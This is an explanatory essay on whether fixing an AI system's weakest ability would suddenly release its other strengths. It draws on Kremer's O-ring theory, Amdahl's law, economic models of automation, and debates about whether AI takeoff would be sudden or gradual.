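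Fourati recommends averaging the results over values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. As support, Fourati cites GPT-5's scores of about 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version, and GPT-4's score of about 6% on a hard set of reasoning questions. This is weak evidence because the percentages are few and come from unrelated scales, and because solving a puzzle doesn't require remembering anything from days earlier. To find out which p fits a real job, someone would have to measure how well a system does that job before and after a single ability improves.

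### When every step has to succeed

The economist Michael Kremer studied jobs in which one mistake can ruin everything else. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, takes the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. If production consists of n tasks, expected output is

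E(y) = kᵅ · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ) · n · B

Here k is the amount of capital (such as machinery), α describes how much extra capital helps, and B is output per worker when everything goes perfectly. Each q is the average share of the product's value that survives one worker's task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product completely or a guaranteed loss of 5% of its value.

The same multiplication works for an AI that needs several skills at once. Imagine a job requiring five, with success rates of 0.99, 0.99, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05. The chance that all five succeed is

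0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.044

or 4.4%. If developers raise the last rate to 0.90, the chance becomes about 80%. Four of the five skills haven't changed, yet the system has gone from nearly always failing to usually succeeding.

The improvement is large because the other skills were already good. If each had succeeded only half the time, the same repair would have raised overall success from 0.3% to 5.6%. Kremer uses this property to explain why firms tend to group skilled workers together, because replacing a mediocre worker with a good one helps most where everyone else rarely makes mistakes.

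A success rate can't exceed 100%, however, and a human professional might also succeed 80% of the time. Multiplying success rates can explain why an AI suddenly becomes usable, but any advantage over people must come from something else, such as speed, cost or the quality of the finished work. For example, an AI that attempts 100 jobs while a professional attempts one would complete about 80 after the weak ability is fixed, compared with four or five before.

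Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent, so failing at one task doesn't change the chance of failing at another. Real failures often occur together, because a confusing document can make several skills fail at once. With only five skills, the assumption hardly matters. Before the repair, overall success can't exceed the worst skill's 5%, whatever the pattern of mistakes. Afterwards it must lie between 78%, if no two skills ever fail on the same job, and 90%, if the other skills fail only on jobs where the worst skill also fails. In a job with hundreds of steps, the range would be much wider.

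### What retries change

Retries can do some of the work of a repair. If each attempt at the job has an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.044)ᴺ

which reaches 80% after 36 attempts. An AI that works quickly and cheaply may be able to afford that. It would then complete about 80% of jobs without any improvement in the weak skill, and the later repair would save attempts more than it would add completed jobs.

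This works only if a person or program can recognise a successful attempt, and if the failed ones do no damage. For example, a program can test whether code runs, so a programmer can discard 35 bad versions. Sending 35 bad emails to a client would do damage, because they can't be taken back.

The attempts also have to be independent. A 5% success rate may mean that the AI succeeds on one try in 20 at any file, or that it can handle one file in 20 and always fails on the others. In the second case, a thousand attempts at each file would still leave the rate at 5%. Retries help only when the AI already has the ability but uses it unreliably.

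The position of the weak step matters too. Kremer describes a variant in which workers catch mistakes between stages. One of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. The best workers belong at the end of such a process, because a late mistake ruins all the earlier work.

Suppose each of the five skills in the example takes an hour, a check follows every step, and any failure sends the job back to the start. If the 5% skill comes first, a finished job takes about 27 hours on average, because most failures waste only an hour. If it comes last, the average is about 105 hours. After the repair, the job averages less than six hours in either order, so the repair saves far more time when the weak step comes last.

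In Kremer's theory, quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good one. *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, by the economist Garett Jones, separates such jobs from "foolproof" ones, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. When an AI can easily retry a task and reliably check the result, the job becomes more like a foolproof one, and fixing the weak ability releases less of the AI's existing strength.

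### Speed and Amdahl's law

Weak spots also limit speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering named after Gene Amdahl, gives the total speed of a job when only part of it gets faster. If an AI does a share a of the work at s times human speed, and the rest proceeds at r times human speed, the total is

S = 1 / (a/s + (1 − a)/r)

This is a harmonic mean with each part weighted by the time it would take a person.

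Suppose a job requires 100 hours of human work. An AI does 90 of those hours' worth at 100 times human speed, which takes 54 minutes, and people do the remaining ten hours. The job now takes 10.9 hours, so it is about 9.2 times faster. An infinitely fast AI would make it only 10 times faster.

Now the AI takes over the rest, at human quality and 20 times human speed. Those ten hours shrink to half an hour, so the whole job takes 1.4 hours, which is about 71 times faster than before any automation. Although the weak ability has only reached human quality, the job is almost eight times faster than when people filled the gap. This large gain depends on the repaired ability being fast as well as adequate. If the AI could do the last part only at human speed, the overall speedup would stay at 9.2 times.

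The size of the last step depends on how much work people were still doing.

| Share already done by AI | Total speed with people doing the rest | Total speed with AI doing the rest | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 33 | 17 times |
| 90% | 9.2 | 71 | 7.8 times |
| 99% | 50 | 96 | 1.9 times |
| 99.9% | 91 | 99.6 | 1.1 times |

If automation reaches 99% before the last weak spot disappears, total speed has already risen to 50 times its original level, and the final step less than doubles it. The last jump is therefore small if progress is gradual, but real progress may not be.

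The formula also assumes that people start their part as soon as the AI needs them. At 99% automation, the 100-hour job takes the AI about an hour and a person another hour. If the AI finishes in the evening and the person starts 16 hours later, the job takes 18 hours. Removing the person would then cut it to just over one hour, making it about 17 times faster, compared with 1.9 times if there were no wait. An office with many jobs could keep the AI busy on other work during the wait, so the wait would reduce the office's total output much less than it would delay any single client's job.

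### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists have studied the same problem at a larger scale, because an economy also depends on many tasks that can't easily replace each other. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combine the output of separate tasks, Y₁ to Yₙ, with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Yₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The formula for total output is the generalised mean without the division by n, with p equal to (σ − 1)/σ. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes p negative and every task essential. If output were infinite in every task but one, total output would only equal the output of that one task.

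Jones and Tonetti choose a σ of 0.3, or a p of about −2.3. In the example with two abilities, the result would rise from 0.13 to 1.35 with that exponent, close to the minimum. They base their choice on studies of how easily firms replace workers with equipment. The elasticity averages 0.3 in one review of that research and is between 0.4 and 0.7 in two more recent papers. Jones and Tonetti treat these values as upper limits on σ, because firms can also change which tasks they automate.

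The history of computers supports a low elasticity. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. With an elasticity (σ) of 0.3 and a 3% share, even infinitely productive computers would raise total output by only about 1.3% if everything else stayed the same.

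Yet the same research suggests that extending machines to new tasks matters a lot. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with machines improving as fast as they did. The estimate is preliminary. To measure which tasks firms automated each year, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

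In their simulations, growth speeds up slowly. When they assume that the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income eventually grows without limit, but only once the last weak links are gone. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives an example of a weak link. A computer can carry out a huge matrix calculation almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. Jones adds that harm can work differently, because breaking one link may be enough to damage the whole chain.

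These findings don't automatically apply to the abilities inside one AI. An elasticity measured across firms over decades describes how an economy responds when farming, transport and accounting improve at different rates. It is little evidence of whether a model with excellent reasoning can work around a poor memory. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". For instance, a model that misremembers facts can look them up with a search tool. This works well for published facts but gives the model no memory of its own dealings with a client. A strength may therefore make up for most of a weakness in a short task but almost none of it in a job lasting weeks.

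*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) gives further reasons to doubt forecasts based on weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all tasks through one shared stock of knowledge, but real companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. Mollick observes something similar in AI companies, whose models improved rapidly at mathematics once weakness there became an obvious barrier. Coey also argues that AI could act as a new supply of workers that grows with investment, and that people and machines may do the difficult tasks together instead of one replacing the other.

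Coey admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model with them. The argument about research incentives is persuasive, but those incentives mainly affect how long a weak spot lasts. They may even make the eventual release smaller, since a weakness that companies fix early has less time to fall behind the other abilities.

### When people can fill the gap

In most offices, a person does the part of a job that an AI can't, so the firm already gets some benefit from the AI's strengths. The weak spot then slows the work instead of blocking it. Much as in Amdahl's law, the person's speed limits how much faster the whole job can get.

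Fixing a weak ability can also raise the standard that the AI must meet. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the saved time on the others and does them better. Automating one task therefore changes the benefit of automating the next.

A simple version has two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. A worker who splits the day evenly achieves 0.5 on each, for a product of 0.25. A machine with a quality of 0.6 on both tasks beats this worker at each. If it takes over one task and the worker spends all day on the other, the product is 0.6 × 1, or 0.6. If it takes over both, the product falls to 0.36. Leaving aside wages and speed, the firm should keep the worker until the machine can match what a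 person achieves with full attention. So an AI may need to reach a specialist's level in its last weak ability, even if it replaced a generalist at everything else.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even when the machines improve smoothly. A firm could then not use an AI for some time and later adopt it for a whole group of tasks at once. Jones and Tonetti reach a different conclusion for tasks that firms can automate one by one. A firm switches to a machine when the machine's cost falls to the worker's, so it gains almost nothing at that moment. The benefit comes in later years, because machines have on average improved at least three percentage points faster per year than people.

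The gain from passing many gates is limited for the same reason. Suppose a successful job earns a firm £1 and a failed one costs it £3. If the AI works alone, the firm breaks even at a success rate of 75%. If the rate rises gradually to 76%, the firm lets the AI start and gains an average of 4p per job. If a repair raises the rate from 4.4% to 80% in one step, the firm gains 20p per job, still far less than the £1 it would gain if every job succeeded.

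Fixing a weak ability causes a larger release only if the weakness has been blocking the use of a strong ability that would already be worth using. A legal requirement can create such a block, as can a step in the task that neither the AI nor any available person can do in time.

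## Would an AI at human level in everything already be far above it in most things?

When an AI's last weak ability reaches a professional's level, the strength this releases depends on how good the AI already is at everything else. People who expect its other abilities to be well above that level usually rely on an argument that AI Impacts calls "uneven skills" in its 2018 review.

### The argument in steps

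Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. To replace a person at a task, an AI needs at least a minimum level in every ability the task requires.
2. An AI's abilities are uneven compared with a person's, so they reach their minimum levels at different times.
3. The abilities that get there early stay there or keep improving while the slower ones catch up.
4. When the slowest ability reaches its minimum, some of the others are therefore well above theirs.
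5. The same applies to a wide range of tasks, so the first AI that can do everything a person can do will do some of it much better.

AI Impacts leaves steps 2 and 3 unstated. It concludes in the text that the AI would be far better than people in "some" abilities, but writes "most" in the caption of the accompanying drawing.

The drawing comes from Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), an online discussion series on Bostrom's book. Grace wrote that a machine at least as good as a person at each mental skill would in practice be much better at many of them, so it might not seem "human-level" at all. A definition of human-level AI by AI Impacts (2014) contains almost the same passage, so the two shouldn't count as independent support. Neither specifies how many skills there are or how uneven they would be, and without that information we can't conclude that the machine would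 be far above human level in most skills rather than just some.

Step 1 is the easiest to dispute, because a strength can sometimes make up for a weakness. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters examined vastly more positions than any person could, but probably evaluated each one less well. In 2023 an amateur repeatedly beat one of the strongest Go programs by slowly surrounding its stones, a threat that a decent club player would have seen. Programs of that kind had been beating the best professionals for years despite this weakness. So an AI may match people at a task while still being worse at one of the abilities they use for it, if its other abilities are far enough above human level to compensate. This supports the idea that a useful AI will be superhuman in some ways, but it also means that the AI may never need to reach human level in everything.

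Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. They use "AGI" for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and expect the first one to be superhuman at many tasks because today's models already are. Their list of AI feats for 2026 includes converting Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The argument depends only on models keeping their current strengths, which future models are unlikely to lose while developers work on the rest. But being superhuman at many tasks doesn't mean being superhuman at most of them, and a list of impressive feats is a poor sample of what people do all day.

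### How large would the gap be?

A simple calculation shows what "most" would require. Suppose researchers measure each of an AI's abilities in standard deviations from the human average, and that the abilities are scattered around the AI's own average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of s. With n independent abilities, the expected distance from the AI's average down to its worst ability is

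gap = cₙ × s

where cₙ depends only on the number of abilities. It is 1.54 for ten abilities and 2.25 for fifty. If all the abilities rise together until the worst one reaches the human average, the AI's average ability will be that far above it.

| Number of abilities | Gap if s = 0.5 | Gap if s = 1 | Gap if s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
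| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.9 |

With ten abilities and a spread of 1, the AI would on average be better than about 94% of people, and about seven of its nine other abilities would be more than one standard deviation above the human average. With fifty abilities, it would on average be better than about 99% of people. Its average lead over people grows slowly with the number of abilities but in direct proportion to the spread.

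Nobody has measured the spread properly. The two-task example from Morris and colleagues gives a spread of 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. If those values held across ten abilities, the gaps would be 2.3 and 1.4. Two tasks are far too few to rely on, but they suggest that assuming a spread of about 1 isn't unreasonable.

Real abilities aren't independent, but a tendency for better models to be better at everything matters little here, because it doesn't change the differences between one model's abilities. Overlap between particular abilities is more of a problem, because if fifty listed skills are really ten abilities under different names, the figure for ten is the right one.

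The bell curve may understate the gap. A model might have nine abilities one standard deviation above the human average and one ability four below it, which is a much longer lower tail than a bell curve would usually give. If all ten abilities rose by four standard deviations, the weakest would reach the human average and the other nine would be five above it. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories and full marks in mathematics, which looks more like this case than like a smooth curve.

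Time horizons roughly illustrate the same effect in hours of work. In METR's early comparison, horizons for using a computer through its screen were 100 times shorter than those in other fields. If that gap had stayed the same, a model that could do eight-hour tasks on a screen would have a horizon of 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, in those other fields. The ratio is old and may well have shrunk, but even a tenfold gap would mean the model could handle two-week projects in those fields.

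### What if developers fix the weakest abilities first?

The calculation assumes that every ability improves at the same rate, so it leaves out the incentive Coey describes for companies to work on whatever is holding them back.

Suppose an AI has ten abilities that average exactly human level with a standard deviation of 1, so that about five are above human level and five below. If developers raise all ten equally until the worst reaches human level, the average ends up 1.5 standard deviations above it. If they raise only the weak ones, the average ends up just 0.4 above. The AI then matches the average person in about half of its abilities and is moderately better, by 0.8 on average, in the other half. It is at least as good as the average person at everything without being far better at most things. This approach also takes much less work. If raising one ability by one standard deviation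 counts as one unit of improvement, raising all ten takes about 15 units and raising only the weak ones takes four.

The result changes if developers turn to the weak abilities later, when the average is already 1 above human level. Only one or two of the ten abilities are still below human level at that point. Raising just those brings the average to 1.1, compared with 1.5 if all ten had risen together. Targeted work can keep the gap from growing, but it can't remove strengths the AI already has. So how far the finished AI exceeds people depends largely on how strong its other abilities were when developers began to concentrate on the weak ones.

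Language models already know more facts than any person and read far faster, so an AI that reaches human level in everything will be far above it in some abilities. Developers may now work mainly on the weak spots, such as planning over months or judging a business decision, and these could end up barely at human level. The AI could then have very large leads in a few abilities and modest ones in many.

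The order in which weak abilities are fixed also matters, because some abilities improve others. Suppose the last weak ability is learning from a small amount of experience, which people do well and models do badly. A model that learned as efficiently as a person could study far more material than a person could in a lifetime, and most of its other abilities would soon improve too. If its abilities looked nearly even right after the fix, they might not stay that way for long. Fixing a weakness in handling laboratory glassware last would not improve other abilities in this way.

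### Speed, copies and shared experience

So far the gap has been one of skill, meaning how well the AI does something. An AI with no unusual skills at all would still differ from a person because it runs on computers. Genewein and colleagues list the main advantages:

- It can take in and produce information quickly. Today's language models can read several books in seconds.
- More computing power can make it think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
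- It can hold more in working memory and memorise much more.
- It can move from one computer to another, including a better one.
- Its operators can copy it exactly, with everything it has learned, and can pause or restore it.
- Copies can share what they learn, either as recordings or directly as changes to their internal settings.

These advantages apply to every skill the AI has, since they don't come from training on a particular subject, and they grow as computers improve. They also don't depend on the AI's skills being uneven. An AI exactly as good as the median accountant at each part of accounting would have a perfectly flat profile, but if it worked 20 times faster, one copy would do four weeks of an accountant's work in a day, and 50 copies would do the work of 1,000 accountants.

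*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) repeats Bostrom's distinction between a superintelligence that is like a faster person, one that is like a large group of people, and one that can do things no person can. Fifty copies of an AI as good as the median accountant would have some of the first two qualities and none of the third. They would finish a year's accounts in a morning, but would make the same kinds of mistakes as the median accountant.

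More copies can't always make up for lower quality, as Kremer's mediocre chefs illustrate. Identical copies may also be worse than a group of people at catching each other's mistakes. Three accountants who check each other's work will catch many errors because they tend to make different ones, while three copies of one AI may all misread the same form in the same way. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for superintelligence at outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. Tens of thousands of copies of a median worker would lack that group's expertise.

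Some of these advantages themselves depend on fixing a weak spot. Sharing experience is of little use while models don't permanently learn from their work. Once one copy could learn an office's unwritten rules, every other copy could have them the same day, whereas a firm has to train each new employee separately. Software has always been copyable, so this would be a capability overhang in the strict sense. Genewein and colleagues caution that a recording of someone else's decisions may not contain enough information to learn how to make them.

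Being digital also has disadvantages. Brains may use less energy than digital computers can, and an AI must convert signals to and from digital form whenever it deals with the physical world. Genewein and colleagues also report an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep, simplified models of the world because they can communicate only slowly. A machine that exchanges huge amounts of data might never need such models, and might not learn to form them. AIs trained on human writing do seem to reason with human concepts, at least to some degree, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

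### A person alone or a person with tools?

AI Impacts' main reply to the uneven-skills argument is that people use a machine's strengths long before the machine can do the whole job. AI Impacts offers this as a reason to doubt a sudden jump, but it also affects how far above people the AI would be, because it changes which people the AI is compared with.

Just before its last repair, the AI is far above human level in nine of its ten abilities and below it in one. An ordinary professional who works with it can supply the missing ability. Together they have the AI's nine strengths and the person's competence in the tenth, which is almost exactly what the repaired AI will have. The repaired AI is therefore far superior to a person working alone, but its work may be only about as good as the pair's.

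This reply works well for strengths that a person can get from a tool. An accountant with a calculator is at no disadvantage against a machine that is a million times better at arithmetic. The reply works less well for knowledge, since a doctor has to suspect a rare disease, or at least think of asking, before an AI's knowledge of it helps. AI Impacts grants that it fails for speed. If a computer reacts quickly but can't drive safely, a human driver can't make use of its quick reactions. Most of the digital advantages are like this, because a person can't be copied and adding one to a fast system slows it down.

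The person working with an AI may also stop contributing. For some years, a strong chess player working with a program could beat the same program playing alone, but by about 2016 human advice had largely stopped helping. Yampolskiy expects the same in general, with the person becoming a "useless bottleneck". Chess favours the machine, though, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. People may remain useful for longer in work such as preparing accounts, where the result has to reflect what the client meant.

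Genewein and colleagues point out that if people are allowed tools in the comparison, the human level keeps rising as technology improves. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. To avoid this, Genewein and colleagues compare AGI with the median individual of today, and for superintelligence they allow the human experts only the technology of 2010. They also considered defining superintelligence as the point at which adding a large group of people to the system no longer improves its results. They rejected this definition, partly because people might wrongly conclude that humans would be obsolete, when someone would still have to decide which results were worthwhile.

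The right comparison depends on the purpose. An employer choosing between an AI and a worker should compare the AI with a worker who has the best tools available, since that is the real alternative. Someone who wants to know what an AI could do without anyone's help or permission should compare it with a person alone, and perhaps with a large organisation.

Cost also affects the employer's comparison. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that matches a person at any price, such as a system that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year, from AI that does so at a person's wage. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, an AI that cost 1,000 times as much as a worker would take about five years to match the worker's wage. Newer systems would probably have better skills by then,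 so the first AI to reach human level at a human wage should be further above people than the first to reach it at any price.

### Every task, most tasks or the average

In this argument, "human level" means human level in every ability. Under a weaker definition, the AI reaches human level earlier, when its other abilities are lower. With a spread of 1 and all abilities rising together, the same calculation gives the following distances between the AI's average ability and the human average.

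| What "human level" requires | Ten abilities | Fifty abilities |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's average matches the human average | 0 | 0 |
| 60% of abilities are at human level or above | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 80% of abilities | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 90% of abilities | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Every ability | 1.5 | 2.2 |

An AI that is at human level on average, or in just over half of its abilities, has hardly any overall lead over people. It will still be well above them in its best abilities, but well below them in its worst. Most of the lead in the bottom row builds up while the last few abilities catch up to human level.

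Published definitions cover the whole range. In the surveys that AI Impacts describes, AI researchers answered questions about machines that do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", a stricter standard than the bottom row. Hendrycks and colleagues require the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls an AI superhuman if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, even if top people still beat it at a few tasks. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes AGI as ten of the most capable people combined into one, who also speaks 100 languages and works for less than the minimum wage. AGI in this sense is far above an ordinary person by definition.

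Even an AI that was exactly average at everything, with no remarkable strengths, would lack the weak spots that nearly everyone has. If people's scores on ten abilities correlate at 0.5 and follow a bell curve, only one person in 11 is at or above the median in all ten. With fifty abilities, it is one in 51. No human is an expert in everything, and Genewein and colleagues accept that a system that only matched experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence.

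Another problem with averages is that someone has to choose what goes into them. Yampolskiy argues that if intelligence means average performance over all possible problems, then AI may already have been ahead of every individual person in 2020, provided someone combined the existing programs into one. Software could by then guess a person's face from a voice recording, or their age and smoking habits from a retinal photograph, and no person can do either. He calls the result "somewhat controversial". It mostly shows that such an average has little to do with usefulness, since no combination of the programs of 2020 could have done an office job.

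The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel take the objection further in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They argue that there is no principled way to divide thinking into tasks and weight them, so one scoring method might rate an AI far above people and an equally reasonable one might rate it below. They note that even a method that penalizes severe weaknesses would involve arbitrary choices. Whether an AI is ahead in "most" things also depends on how abilities are divided. An AI that is better than people at mathematics but worse at memory and planning is ahead in one ability out of three. If someone splits mathematics into five branches, the same AI is ahead in five out of seven.

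This objection weakens any claim about how far above people an AI would be "overall", including the averages in the tables above. It weakens claims about a particular job less. For example, an employer could list the abilities needed to prepare a tax return and test how well people and machines perform each one. For that job, "every ability" means every ability on the list, so the employer could check the uneven-skills argument one ability at a time.

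An AI at human level in everything may also never exist as a distinct stage. A reply in the discussion of *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* suggests that AI might remain obviously worse than people at some things and better at others until it reaches superintelligence. Grace concludes that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any AI meets the strict definition. For example, an AI that can't smell whether milk has gone off would fail a test of every human ability, but it could still do the accounting for a whole industry.

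## Would the gains come suddenly or in steps?

An AI that can do the accounting for a whole industry might take over that work within a month or over twenty years, and could end up equally skilled either way. How suddenly this happens depends on how the last weak spot disappears and how much people were already using the AI's other abilities.

### How to size a jump

AI Impacts sizes a discontinuity, a jump well above the past trend, in years of earlier progress. For a measure that grows by doubling, this is

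size = log₂(new value / predicted value) × doubling time

When a trend is already steep, even a small discontinuity can matter a great deal in practice. Suppose time horizons double every four months, and the trend predicts 10 hours for the next model. If that model manages 80 hours, it is three doublings, or one year, ahead of the trend, and it can do two weeks of work instead of a day or so. A ten-year jump would require 30 doublings, or a horizon of about ten billion hours.

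AI Impacts considers jumps of more than about ten years of progress rare. By 2018 it had verified around five, in areas including nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors and rocket cars. It leaves out measures that start from zero, because otherwise the first scooter of any new brand would count as an infinitely large jump. The number of tax returns an AI prepares without human help would be such a measure. AI Impacts argues that if a first of this kind matters, some broader measure that people already track will also jump, such as the profit a firm can make from its resources.

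Progress can also be very fast without any discontinuity. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, and someone who checks only once a year may think it has jumped. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, warns that yearly assessments would be too slow if AI with very large effects arrives in the late 2020s. It recommends following several indicators in real time.

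### The missing piece

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats the speed of AI progress as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how strongly a system resists improvement. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, it could be very low if researchers find one last key insight when much else is ready. An AI that had lacked only that insight could go from below human level to far above it in very little time.

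Bostrom also considers an AI that has both specialised techniques and a general reasoning ability, and uses whichever works better. Suppose the specialised techniques score 50 and gain 2 points a year, while general reasoning scores 10 and gains 10 points a year. For five years, the AI improves by 2 points a year. General reasoning then overtakes the specialised techniques at a score of 60, and the AI starts improving by 10 points a year. Its score never jumps, but the faster improvement would surprise anyone who had tracked only the overall score.

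Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AI will probably cross some kind of threshold. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare it to a nuclear chain reaction. A little extra uranium can turn a shrinking reaction into a growing one, even though the physics is the same. Over 500 generations, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about seven if each produces 0.99 new ones on average, but multiply to about 145,000 if each produces 1.01.

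Yudkowsky and Soares see evidence in human evolution of a threshold beyond which abilities grow suddenly. A human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger, yet only humans have been to the moon. Nobody knows which change mattered most. AI systems have had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so they may not face the thresholds that human ancestors did. But Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI may be held back by poor long-term memory and a lack of continual learning (the ability to keep learning from new experience), and that everything else might "click" once a company fixes those.

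AI Impacts doubts that evolution tells us much here. Natural selection favoured apes for surviving and getting on well with other apes, not for scientific ability. AI companies try to make their systems useful, so they are more likely to find the useful stages in between. People may also owe much of their success to sharing ideas through language, and less to better individual brains. Size alone is also a poor guide, because by Yudkowsky and Soares's figures GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, so AI has already grown by a factor of three or four several times over. They add that their wider warning about superintelligence doesn't depend on a sudden jump.

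Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, makes a more specific prediction in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He expects a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once they can learn on the job, because every copy could use what all the others had learned. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models, for jobs such as tidying up transcripts and choosing clips to post. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, and they never got better with practice as his human editors had. He compares using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, which would never teach anyone to play.

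Mollick's "reverse salient", the single technical or social problem that holds back a whole system, is a missing piece of this kind. In One Useful Thing, he argues that such a problem can make it look as though AI will never manage a task, when only one weakness stands in the way. He expects little warning before AI companies fix the next one. But an obvious bottleneck attracts many researchers, and some of them are likely to find partial fixes before anyone finds a complete one.

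### Wouldn't a worse version come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that a worse version of something is usually easier to build than a good one. If a worse version of human-level AI would have almost as much impact, the world will change greatly before the good version arrives. He thinks the history of technology mostly supports this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

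*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% in recent decades, so even his "slow" scenario would be faster than anything in economic history. He first put the chance of a faster takeoff at about one in three, then raised it to between 40% and 50%. He put most of that on cases close to the boundary and less than 10% on an abrupt leap.

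Christiano's argument is weaker if the missing ability is of little use until it is reliable. An assistant that remembers half of a client's instructions may be no more useful than one that remembers none, because someone still has to check everything. A worse version would still come first, but it would have little effect.

Different jobs become possible for AI at different levels of ability. Suppose the memory that jobs require is spread evenly between 0 and 100 points, and AI memory rises from 0 by 10 points a year. Another 10% of jobs then becomes possible each year, even though each job has a sharp threshold. If four-fifths of jobs instead require between 50 and 60 points, and the rest are spread evenly over the other levels, only about 11% of jobs become possible in the first five years, and 80% become possible in the sixth.

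AI Impacts expects something closer to the even spread, because people's own skills vary widely and AI's lead or lag will differ from task to task. That seems right for abilities that vary a lot between people, such as mathematics, which some jobs barely use and others depend on. It is less convincing for abilities that nearly everyone has, such as remembering what the boss said last month. Employers can count on that ability, so they have had no reason to design jobs that don't require it. Many of those jobs could therefore open to AI at about the same level of AI memory.

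### What a known payoff does

Another argument against a jump is that companies will spend heavily to reach a threshold they know is valuable. In a hypothetical example from AI Impacts, guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel at just over 500 metres per second, but today's guns reach only 100. Manufacturers know this, so they put money into a faster gun until it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. When the gun appears, bullet speed jumps, but value for money hardly changes because the price is so much higher.

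The same reasoning suggests that AI companies will spend heavily to fix any weakness known to be holding back a lot of value, and that the cost would cancel out much of the gain. AI Impacts admits that the argument is theoretical and that it doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. Nuclear weapons fit the argument, since explosive power per kilogram jumped but damage per dollar didn't obviously jump.

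The argument depends on the assumption that spending more brings the solution closer, which is reasonable when progress depends on buying chips or paying people to write practice problems. But if nobody has had the right idea yet, a company could spend a hundred times as much and still be stuck, and the idea, once found, might be cheap to use.

AI also differs from guns in how its costs are spread. Each fast gun is expensive to make, but a company pays to develop a software fix once and can then give it to every customer. Suppose a fix costs $50 billion to develop and is worth $5,000 a year to each of 20 million users. Together they gain $100 billion in the first year. If rival companies find similar fixes and compete on price, users will keep most of that gain, and their value for money will jump. The companies may still make little profit after paying for the research.

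Even where the argument works, it applies only to value for money. An army facing the new guns would care how fast the bullets are, whatever the guns cost. So heavy investment makes a sudden jump in profits less likely, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump in what AI can do.

### Workarounds and human help

Some of the gain from fixing a weak spot may come before the fix, through workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues call capability contortions. They warn that these workarounds can create a "brittle illusion of general capability" and mislead people about how close AGI is. But if a workaround already does most of what a proper fix would do, the fix will release little additional capability.

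How much a workaround achieves depends on whether someone can write the experience down. In Patel's trials, models made good suggestions after he had rewritten a few of their paragraphs, but they lost this gain when the session ended. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary. Patel found that it then often undid an improvement that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expects summaries to work even less well outside software, where less of the work is in text.

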